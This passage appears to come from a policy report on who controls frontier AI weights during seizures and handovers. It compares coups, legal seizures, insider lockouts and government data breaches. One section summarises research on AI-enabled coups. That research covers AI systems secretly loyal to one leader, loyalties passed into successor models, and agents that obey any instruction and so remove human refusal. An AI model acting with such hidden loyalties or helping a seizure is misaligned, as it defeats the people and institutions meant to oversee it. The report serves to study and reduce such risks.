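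This coup came closer to a loss of control than the French and American cases, because the lawful president had no control for three days. To take it from him, the plotters needed the KGB, the security service that ran both his bodyguards and his telephones, but they did not need to break a code. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet collapse, broke up the KGB and gave these two jobs to separate agencies.

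### Soviet missiles in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 long-range missiles and dozens of bombers. The smaller tactical weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. Moscow kept the launch codes. Yeltsin had agreed to confer with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before any launch, but they had no technical way to stop him.

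Physical possession of the warheads passed to Ukraine in stages. In April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk put the strategic forces on Ukrainian soil under his defence ministry, and by the end of the month their officers had sworn allegiance to Ukraine. Staff at two warhead stores followed in May, and the rest by 1993. Ukraine then had custody of the warheads but could not launch them.

| Action | Could Ukraine do it? |
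|---|---|
| Refuse to send warheads to Russia | Yes. Kravchuk halted the withdrawal of tactical weapons for a time in 1992 |
| Block a Russian launch from its soil | Not technically, though it sought a way |
| Launch a missile in 1992 | No, because Moscow had the codes |
| Aim the missiles at Moscow | Not as they stood. They could not hit anything nearer than the Urals |
| Get round the codes, given time | Disputed |
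| Make replacement warheads | Not without building a new industry |

Sources disagree on whether Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons. King's College London argues that Ukraine couldn't have launched the missiles or used the warheads, and that its economic crisis made the obstacles worse. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* cites Western analysts who thought it could have broken the codes and gained full control in 12 to 18 months. Sokov reports that experts in Russia's own rocket forces estimated nine months. He also describes a Ukrainian military study from late 1991 that found taking control possible in principle but advised against it, because the country would have had to pay for everything else a nuclear power needs. These views conflict less than they seem to. Ukraine could not have fired a missile in the first months, but it had skilled missile engineers and held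 the weapons for years, so the codes may only have delayed its control of them.

Historians also differ over what Ukraine's leaders wanted. Sokov thinks they seriously considered becoming a nuclear power. Sinovets and Budjeryn, in *Interpreting the Bomb*, question whether those leaders thought about the weapons in terms of deterrence, as American strategists would. In *Proliferation and Succession*, Budjeryn (2022) attributes disarmament partly to US leadership and to international rules about which states could legitimately have nuclear weapons. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1994, and the last warheads had left the other former Soviet republics for Russia by 1996, according to the Belfer Center.

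Someone who seized an AI system's weights could use them almost at once if they were unencrypted. Strong encryption could keep them useless for far longer than the nine months estimated for Ukraine's missiles, as long as nobody in the building has the key.

### Why nobody seized a weapon

Technical locks mattered most in Ukraine, which inherited the warheads but not the codes. They made no difference in the United States in 1974 or 2021, because a president's codes work whatever his state of mind. In Algeria, the closest thing to a lock was the device's dependence on its tower.

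Professional norms mattered more in Algeria and Moscow, where officers eventually refused the plotters. But norms can fail when they are most needed. Thiry wavered, and in Crimea the keepers of the briefcase and their superiors went along with the KGB. Sokov considers the military's sense of duty the strongest defence in a political crisis, but thinks it is weakest when the state that officers swore to serve disappears. In Ukraine, officers in charge of bombers and warheads changed sides.

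The crises were also short. Reagan was in surgery for hours, and both coups collapsed within four days, before anyone had much time to bypass a lock or win over more officers. The exception was Ukraine, where the uncertainty lasted more than two years without a seizure, probably because its government wanted foreign recognition and the United States made disarmament a condition of good relations.

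Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and credited the outcomes to careful people rather than luck. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns against such confidence in people's ability to control nuclear crises. Luck played a part in at least the timing of one alarm. In January 1995, Russia's early-warning system reacted to a Norwegian research rocket, and for several minutes some officials feared an attack. Yeltsin was in office and could be reached. If a similar alarm had occurred on 19 August 1991, Gorbachev would have been cut off and the coup plotters in charge of the defence ministry.

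The known cases may also be a misleading sample. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991) reports that on 21 August 1991 the Soviet foreign minister said the structure of military command had not changed in any way. The officers' testimony about the briefcase appeared in a book two years later, and only because the coup had failed and prosecutors had questioned them. A government that survived a more dangerous moment, in China or Pakistan for example, might never reveal it. Participants who do talk may exaggerate the danger or play it down.

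Six cases would prove little even if they were a fair sample. If each crisis had a 40% chance of a seizure, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.6⁶) that all six passed without one.

### Successors, codes and whom to obey

A named successor helps only if people accept that the post is vacant. Nixon resigned in writing, so nobody doubted that Ford was president. In 1981 everyone knew that Bush came next, but nobody had declared Reagan unable to serve. The Soviet plotters had a successor too, Vice President Gennady Yanaev, who by law could take over from an incapacitated president. There is no evidence that the military gave him a nuclear briefcase. Military leaders knew that Gorbachev's illness was an excuse and that he might return.

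Officers also need a way to check who is giving an order. De Gaulle believed that his commanders would recognise his voice, but software can now imitate voices. Codes are better, and they can change hands at an exact time. On 20 January 2021 Donald Trump flew to Florida before Joe Biden's inauguration. According to press reports at the time, one nuclear briefcase went with him, another stayed in Washington for Biden, and Trump's codes stopped working at noon.

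A valid code doesn't prove that the person using it has the right to. The officers guarding Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase had a clear rule to take orders only from him, but the KGB controlled their doors and telephones, so they couldn't ask him what he wanted. An AI lab's administrators would need a similar rule stating whose orders count and from what time, and a way to reach that person without going through anyone who might want to take over.

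## Seizure of an AI system by officials, executives or insiders

A clear rule about whose orders count makes a takeover harder, but people may disagree about the rule during a handover. An official might stretch a legal power beyond its purpose, rival executives might each claim to run the company, or an administrator might misuse access that nobody has removed. All of them need others to cooperate, or at least not to interfere.

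Research on military coups helps explain why people go along with a seizure of power. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) is an interview with a researcher at Forethought, an AI strategy institute, who draws on the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh. In Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they back whoever they expect to win. Plotters may announce victory over the radio, or call the generals together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority can win this way even if most of the army privately supports the government.

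Lab staff who refuse to help seize an AI system risk their jobs rather than their lives, which should make refusing easier, but a handover makes it harder than usual. An engineer would normally ask a manager about a strange instruction. During a handover, the manager may have left, and many genuine instructions will also seem strange.

### Emergency powers and the steel mills

An official who wants control of a company's model needs a legal power, or something that looks like one, and staff who will carry out the order. The company's executives can refuse and go to court. They are less likely to do so if they are about to leave the company or start working for the government.

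In the United States, the legal power most likely to be used is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress passed the Act for the Korean War but has since widened its definition of national defence. Presidents have used it to get ventilators and baby formula, and in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

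The Defense Production Act probably doesn't let the government take over a lab. It originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to demand a model without its usual restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. An executive who wilfully disobeys an order can be sent to prison for up to a year.

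The main limit on presidential seizure comes from the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April that year, hours before a strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them producing for the Korean War. The companies' presidents kept running the mills, but on the government's behalf. On 2 June the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize them. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure.

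Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes and decided against it. An AI company could make a similar argument from the lapse of the requisition power.

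The ruling came 55 days after the seizure, and Truman returned the mills at once. A court could also order the government to give back an AI system, but the order would not undo any copying, so a judge would have to act within hours to protect the weights.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the department began to insist on using Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those terms were in force.

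On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

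Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act. He relied on two procurement laws, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a chance to respond first and misused one of the two laws. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential days before he called it a threat to national security.

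In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts on 25 September (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The 2–1 majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely.

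Nobody seized a model in this dispute, and Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Anthropic's refusal prevented the department from getting Claude on the department's terms. But the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude, so officials who ignored them might never have been caught.

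The courts were also slow. Lin ruled six months after the president's order and six days before the department's deadline for removing Anthropic's products. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems, according to MeriTalk.

### DOGE's access to federal systems

New officials can also arrive before anyone has settled what they may do. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team meant to modernise government technology and cut costs. He ordered agencies to give it full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems, according to GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026).

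Some senior officials resisted. Press reports at the time said the top career official at the Treasury and the acting head of the Social Security Administration both left after disputes over access. Their departures would have discouraged others from refusing.

At the Treasury, one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data from three payment systems in January and February 2025. MeriTalk's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems Created IT Security Risks* reports that the bureau that runs the systems also mistakenly gave this employee the power to change and delete data in one of them. GAO found no evidence of changes. The same employee sent personal information outside the bureau without its approval, according to FedScoop, but bureau officials considered the disclosure low risk. A federal judge barred DOGE staff from the payment systems in February and later let in some who had completed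 training.

The Social Security case was more serious. On 20 March 2025 a judge temporarily barred DOGE staff from personal records at the Social Security Administration. A whistleblower alleged that the agency widened their access the next evening and did not revoke it until 24 March, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026). In January 2026 the Justice Department acknowledged that DOGE staff could still see data after the judge's order, and that some of their actions might have violated the order (Michigan Public, *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data*, 2026).

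DOGE staff had also shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Representative Larson, reported that the agency could not tell what they had shared or whether it was still there. In March 2026 the agency's inspector general was reviewing a further, unproven complaint that a DOGE employee had misused data (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*, 2026). The Supreme Court had let DOGE back into the records in June 2025 while the lawsuit continued.

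GAO spent 18 months examining DOGE's access at six other agencies but could not establish its extent. Four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage with the audit, according to Bracken (2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found that DOGE staff did not access IT systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025 (*National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems*, 2026).

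The DOGE case is better evidence of how quickly access can spread when a new leader demands all of it at once than it is of seizure. DOGE staff had the president's backing, and the disputes were about the limits of their authority. None of these findings shows that they took control of a system against the government's wishes.

### Five days at OpenAI

The best-known fight over who runs a frontier lab took place at OpenAI in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

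| Date in 2023 | What happened | Chief executive at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it | Mira Murati, interim |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and managers pressed the board to bring him back | Murati |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks failed and the board chose a replacement from outside | Emmett Shear, interim |
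| Monday 20 November | Microsoft offered Altman a job, and most of the staff threatened to follow him | Shear |
| Tuesday 21 November | The two sides agreed that Altman would return under a mostly new board | Shear, until Altman took over |

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman. Money may have influenced some of the staff, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

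The board had the legal authority to direct OpenAI's models throughout, acting through whoever was chief executive. But the engineers had working access, and by Monday nearly all of them had sided against the board. Microsoft hosted the models and had broad rights to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive said that week that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. If Shear and Altman had given conflicting orders about a model, the staff would probably have obeyed Altman, even though he had no formal position. There is no public sign that either side tried to use the models against the other, and ChatGPT kept running.

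An executive trying to take over a lab in a dispute like this needs the loyalty of the people who run the machines, and a board vote may not provide it. At OpenAI, the staff's refusal was enough to reverse a decision that the board was entitled to make. The board was supposed to be the check on Altman, so whether the staff's refusal was a safeguard or the failure of one depends on whether the board was right. Staff would have less power in a sale because the buyer might already plan to replace many of them.

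### An administrator who keeps the passwords

An insider with administrator access may not need a senior position or a legal argument to take control of a system. In July 2008 Terry Childs, who ran San Francisco's main computer network, refused to give his managers the passwords during a dispute over his job. He said they weren't authorised to have them. The network kept working, but for 12 days nobody else could administer it. Childs, by then in jail, gave the passwords to the mayor, and a jury later convicted him of a computer crime.

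An administrator of an AI system could lock others out and also put the system to work. An insider might use a model without its safeguards, or give new instructions to agents that already have access to other systems. A colleague who must approve the change could block it, as could a security officer who sees it in time. During a handover, the approver may have left, while the insider's account is still open because the institution taking over needs someone who knows the system.

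### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove leaders' need for human cooperation. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse, but a leader who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need to persuade them.

Suppose a seizure needs ten people and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If AI agents that obey every instruction do eight of the ten jobs, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. In practice, people's decisions aren't independent, because one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse, as OpenAI's staff letter probably did, but it would not have that effect on these agents.

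Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. They might appear to serve an institution while being secretly loyal to someone else, and the first generation of such systems could build the same loyalty into the next. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. In the worst case, an executive uses loyal AI researchers to put secret loyalties into military systems. Davidson and colleagues were writing about systems far more capable than those of April 2025, and they don't estimate how many leaders would try this.

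Filan objects that arms manufacturers already make weapons powerful enough for a coup and haven't staged one. Davidson replies that the manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons, and that several companies would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a market with only one or two leading AI companies would remove the second. This reply works for a military coup only if robots can replace soldiers. Taking control of a lab requires much less, because the people who might refuse are mostly engineers and administrators.

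Davidson and colleagues accept that seizing power would be hard if everyone had similar AI systems, but they note that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. They cite an estimate that, once AI research is fully automated, there is a 40% chance of making three years' worth of progress in four months. A short lead could then be decisive. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* expects rivals to catch up quickly with Anthropic's Mythos model, which would make exclusive access harder to keep. But it also argues that wider access to hacking ability would let smaller groups cause political disruption, though this is much easier than running a government.

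*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that concentrated power doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe, so a convincing scenario has to explain why the means of correcting it fail. Davidson and colleagues explain how refusal by staff and soldiers could fail, but their case is weaker on courts, elections and rival companies, which a leader would also have to overcome.

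Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. They admit that it is unclear what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. A contested handover involves this kind of disagreement, and a system that can't tell who is in charge may obey whoever controls its administrator account.

Leaders could also use fear of a coup as an excuse for one. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online version of the argument, warns that leaders might respond to this fear by installing their own allies at AI labs. Another replies that only one small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone does better by preventing it. That is generally true but may not persuade a leader who expects to win.

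### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Official stretching a legal power | Dispute inside a company | Insider with administrator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written order of succession | Little help, because the official usually holds a lawful post | Tells staff whom to obey while the dispute continues | Helps colleagues spot a false instruction |
| Limits on use that survive a change of owner | Give the company grounds to refuse | Stop the winner from changing the rules at once | Help only if software enforces them |
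| Logs held by a third party | Give a court evidence | Show what each side did with the models | Make misuse harder to hide |

A written order of succession is the easiest remedy to adopt. It should list who may give orders, define when a post is vacant, and cover disputes in which two people claim the same post. A sensible rule for such disputes is that staff keep existing services running but don't copy the weights, change the safeguards or create new administrators. However, anyone could then halt a lab's work by starting a dispute. A succession rule would not have settled OpenAI's crisis, because the staff knew whom the board had appointed and rejected the choice.

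Limits on use are harder to preserve because a new owner can rewrite the company's policy. The seller therefore has to put the limits in the sale contract and give an independent body the right to enforce them. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own, though the Anthropic dispute shows that it can punish a supplier for keeping them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy military AI from several companies to reduce the danger of secret loyalties. But Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so having several suppliers weakens each one's power to refuse unless they all insist on the same limits.

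Developers can also train a model to refuse prohibited uses, and those refusals would still work if nobody enforced the contract. But anyone who holds the weights may be able to train the refusals away. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that can stop even a company's most senior executives from accessing an unrestricted model.

Logs can't stop a seizure, but people may hesitate if they know an outsider will see what they did. The outsider needs its own copy because an auditor who has to ask the audited agency for records may not get them, as GAO's difficulties show. The system should send each entry to the outsider as it is made, before an administrator can alter it. Because the logs may contain secrets, the outsider could store them encrypted and open them only for a court or an inspector with authority over both institutions.

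## Whether the receiving institution would guard the system better

Outside logs and limits on use can restrain any holder, but a government that takes over a lab for security reasons claims that it would guard the weights better than the company did. If it would not, later gains in security never offset the risk of the move, as the break-even calculation showed.

### The case for the state

In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lab could make itself as secure as a secretive trading firm, but could not stop China's spies if its weights were their top priority. The US government can vet staff intensively, imprison those who leak and guard data centres like military bases. It also has the National Security Agency, which knows how other states attack because it does similar work. Aschenbrenner admits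 that the government's record is imperfect. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, and that getting the chance below 10% would take something close to a government project. He doesn't say how the expert reached this estimate.

Aschenbrenner also argues that competition discourages security. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security may fall behind a rival that doesn't, even if the country would gain from every lab accepting it. This is a good argument for making all labs follow the same rules, which the state could do without holding the weights. But in *The Project*, another essay in the series, he concludes that security alone requires a government project. He expected one by 2027 or 2028, probably as a joint venture resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

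Some of the state's advantages are smaller than they look. Stealing a company's trade secrets can already bring up to 10 years in prison, and economic espionage up to 15, though giving defence secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence. Counterintelligence is a much bigger advantage. An agency can read a foreign service's messages, which no lab can lawfully do, and may learn of a theft while the spies are still planning it. But the agency could warn the lab without taking the weights.

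A congressional commission recommended a state AI programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which criticises the comparison. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) made the security case for a state project, asserting that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If so, a state that took over a lab's staff and machines would also take over the spies, just as Marriott inherited the intruders already in Starwood's network when it bought the company.

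Most later proposals stop short of a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies may lack the resources or information to protect their weights alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) favours partnerships in which the government provides secure infrastructure and counterintelligence while companies do the research. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a "soft nationalization" already under way in the United States, in which labs stay private but officials gain early access to models and a say over their release. This changes who makes decisions more than how well the weights are guarded, so it does little to address Aschenbrenner's worry about theft.

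Some people want nationalisation for other reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. That argument could hold even if the state were worse at keeping out spies.

### The case against

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) merged into one project. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might be stronger and come sooner, before its defences were ready. If it had enough staff and buildings, it could give attackers more ways in than several smaller projects combined.

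In the model used earlier, these effects can cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that three labs have similar models and each faces two serious attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success each time. The combined rate of theft is 0.12 a year. A single project that cut the chance of success to 1% would halve that rate if it faced the same six attempts, but if it attracted twelve, the rate would still be 0.12. The gain also depends on all three labs joining, because a thief who would be satisfied with any of the three models could otherwise attack a lab that stayed out.

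Forethought therefore finds the net effect on theft unclear. It thinks a single project would do more to keep weights from weaker attackers than from China, which has the means to try harder. It tentatively concludes that centralising would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, not because of poor security.

Forethought also worries that China might respond to a single American project by merging its own efforts and speeding up, which would leave both governments less time for security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) likewise warns that a careless central project could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement.

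The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 that government ownership would replace experiment with administrative approval, reward companies for pleasing politicians and give officials influence over what models say. It was not writing about stolen weights, but slower technical work would presumably delay new defences too. It also cites OECD findings that political interference in state-owned companies makes it unclear who is responsible for what, which is a security problem in any institution.

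The institute's main examples of stagnation are regulated airlines and broadcasters, which are poor guides to a weapons project. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945 under military secrecy, so state control doesn't always slow technical work. But the Soviet Union stole the bomb's design from Los Alamos.

### Three thefts from the US government

Aschenbrenner lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files among examples of what foreign spies can do. It is also evidence of how badly a government can guard secrets, as is the loss of hacking tools by two intelligence agencies between about 2013 and 2016.

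| Holder | What the thief took | Time to discovery | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Background files on 21.5 million people and fingerprints of 5.6 million | 343 days after the intruder got in | Ignored warnings, weak logins |
| CIA ("Vault 7") | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, including hacking tools | 321 days, when WikiLeaks announced it | No monitoring, shared passwords |
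| NSA ("Shadow Brokers") | Hacking tools, total unknown; the first release was 234 megabytes | About three years until publication | Unresolved, possibly an operative's mistake |

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the background investigations of people who applied for security clearances, including details of their debts, drug use and mental health. Krebs on Security gives the timeline from a congressional inquiry. OPM learned of one intruder in March 2014 and watched the intruder for two months to gather intelligence. On 7 May a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials. OPM expelled the first on 27 May and thought it had solved the problem, but the second stayed and copied the investigation files that summer. OPM found the first sign of the second intruder on 15 April 2015.

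The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a staff report released by the committee's Republican chairman, concluded that the breach was preventable and blamed leaders who had ignored their inspector general's repeated advice. According to SecurityWeek, those warnings went back to at least 2005. Federal rules had long required a second proof of identity for remote logins, but OPM didn't adopt this measure, which would have shut the intruder out, until early 2015.

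The breach, widely attributed to China, shows that vetting carries a risk of its own. A state that investigates every AI researcher creates a file on each one's weaknesses, and a foreign intelligence service that steals those files learns whom to blackmail or bribe.

The CIA's loss began with a dispute between colleagues. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how managers moved Schulte, a software developer, to another branch in March 2016. He then restored his own administrator rights to his old project. Managers noticed and transferred administrator rights from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on a server. On 20 April he used it to restore his rights, copy the backups and delete hundreds of log files.

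This was a very small handover, and it failed because managers cancelled the old administrator's rights without closing his open session. The threat of prison didn't deter him. His 40-year sentence also covered other crimes, including possession of child abuse images.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that users shared administrator passwords, nothing effective stopped them from using removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. The unit had put building weapons ahead of securing its own systems, and a race between AI projects would increase that kind of pressure. The network had met every requirement then in force, and no single officer had the power to ensure that all the agency's systems were secure. The task force could give only a very wide range for how much was stolen because the network kept too few records. It admitted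 that if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state, the CIA might still not have known.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the network's "Gold" folder of finished tools, which was better protected and held several terabytes. A frontier model's weights are about that size, so size and extra protection may help prevent their theft too.

The NSA's case is harder to judge because nobody has settled how its hacking tools reached the Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group that began publishing them in August 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the newest files dated from 2013. Fortune's *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), a Reuters story based on anonymous officials, says investigators suspected that someone had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier. That person soon admitted the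 error. The NSA watched for other people using the tools, saw none, and did not warn the companies whose products the tools could break into.

A year later the investigators were less sure. GigaLaw's *NSA Still Evaluating Impact of Hacking by 'Shadow Brokers'* (2017) reports that they still could not tell whether a hacker, an insider or both were responsible. By May 2026 nobody had faced charges over the leak, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017) notes that one of the tools had helped the WannaCry ransomware infect hundreds of thousands of computers.

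Aschenbrenner wants the NSA's expertise for AI more than any other agency's, so the NSA's failure to protect its tools is important evidence. If the mistake theory is right, the tools leaked because the agency was using them outside its own buildings. A state that runs a model on many servers, for many departments, would face the same problem.

### Sharing custody with allies

A national project keeps out other governments, including friendly ones. Several countries could instead hold a system jointly or give it to an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allies led by the United States, and ranks that partnership as less secure than a national project but more secure than a company.

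The Manhattan Project supports the first half of that ranking. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that when Klaus Fuchs joined the project as part of a British team, the US Army accepted Britain's certification that he could be trusted without further inquiry. MI5, Britain's security service, had received a report in the 1930s that Fuchs was a Communist but gave it little weight because it came from Nazi officials. In New York he was one of three Britons with complete access to Columbia University's work on enriching uranium, and at Los Alamos he worked on the bomb.

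The committee estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. All except David Greenglass had gained access through the British or Anglo-Canadian projects, though Bruno Pontecorvo may not have passed anything on before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. Like the allies' vetting, the Army's own checks had failed, missing Greenglass and others.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exploited a weakness in security at Urenco, a commercial partnership that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974, although he had only a limited clearance, he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo helping to translate secret German centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used what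 he had learned to build its enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The designs were German, but in practice their protection depended on a Dutch contractor's decision about who could translate them. A thief can choose which partner to attack, so one careless member can lose what the others guard well. Suppose five countries each hold a full copy and each has an independent 2% chance a year of losing it. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one member's chance is 10% instead, the combined chance rises to 17%, and even perfect security at the other four would only bring it down to 10%. The partners would do better to help their weakest member, or not give it a copy, than to improve their own security.

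Members may also use their access for their own purposes. From 1991 a UN commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, using many inspectors lent by governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. US officials said they had helped the inspectors find hidden weapons and denied using them for any other purpose. Iraq never resumed cooperating with the commission, and in December 1999 the UN replaced it with a body that employed its own inspectors. The case is better evidence of divided loyalties than of weak custody, because the inspectors were examining Iraq's secrets rather than guarding a secret that members shared.

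### The country with the servers

An international body's servers have to be in some country, and that country's police and soldiers can enter the building whatever the treaty says. In 1956, for example, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mostly British and French. Britain, France and Israel invaded but withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal.

If the weights were encrypted and the key was held abroad, an AI project's members could refuse to unlock the system after a seizure, which the canal's owners couldn't do. But the weights have to be unencrypted inside the chips while the model runs, so a host that moved fast enough might get them before anyone cut off its access. The host could also exclude its partners without sending soldiers, as the US did in June 2026 when it ordered that foreign nationals be barred from two of Anthropic's models.

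The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which preceded the US proposal to the United Nations, suggested spreading atomic plants among several countries so that a country that seized the ones on its soil would gain no great lead over the others. For AI, the equivalent would be placing a copy of the weights in each country, which makes seizure less rewarding but theft easier. Whether this is better than keeping the weights in one host country depends on whether the members fear seizure by the host more than theft by outside spies.

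### Which comparisons are fair

Counting known leaks is a poor way to compare states with companies. Intelligence agencies hold far more secrets than AI labs do, and have faced determined foreign services for decades. The public rarely hears when an agency stops a spy. If the NSA kept a hundred sets of tools safe for each one it lost, outsiders would know only about the loss. But secrecy also hides failures, and an agency may not know its own record. The CIA has admitted that it might have missed a quieter theft.

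Comparing similar thefts is fairer. Schulte at the CIA and Linwei Ding at Google were both software engineers who copied their employers' files. The CIA took 321 days to learn of its loss, and Google took more than a year and a half to find Ding's first uploads. US officials have blamed China for both the OPM intrusion, which went unnoticed for 343 days, and the Starwood intrusion, which went unnoticed for more than four years. Two pairs of cases prove very little, particularly since the CIA learned of its loss only from WikiLeaks. But they don't support the conclusion, drawn from the government's failures, that companies are safer.

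The personnel office is also a poor comparison for a state AI project, which would presumably be better guarded. The CIA's hacking unit is a much closer one, because it had cleared staff, a classified network and skilled developers working in a hurry. The Fuchs case is a fair test of one ally relying on another's vetting, but not of whether an alliance would be safer than a company.

Comparing today's lab with a planned state facility is unfair. The lab might improve just as much with the same money and help, and its weights wouldn't have to move. A better test is to have one team of government hackers attack both the lab and the proposed site, with the same time and budget. *AI Security Priorities* already recommends such tests for private labs. An inspector with access to both sets of results could compare them without publishing either, so officials would not have to reveal their secret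 successes to show that their site was safer.

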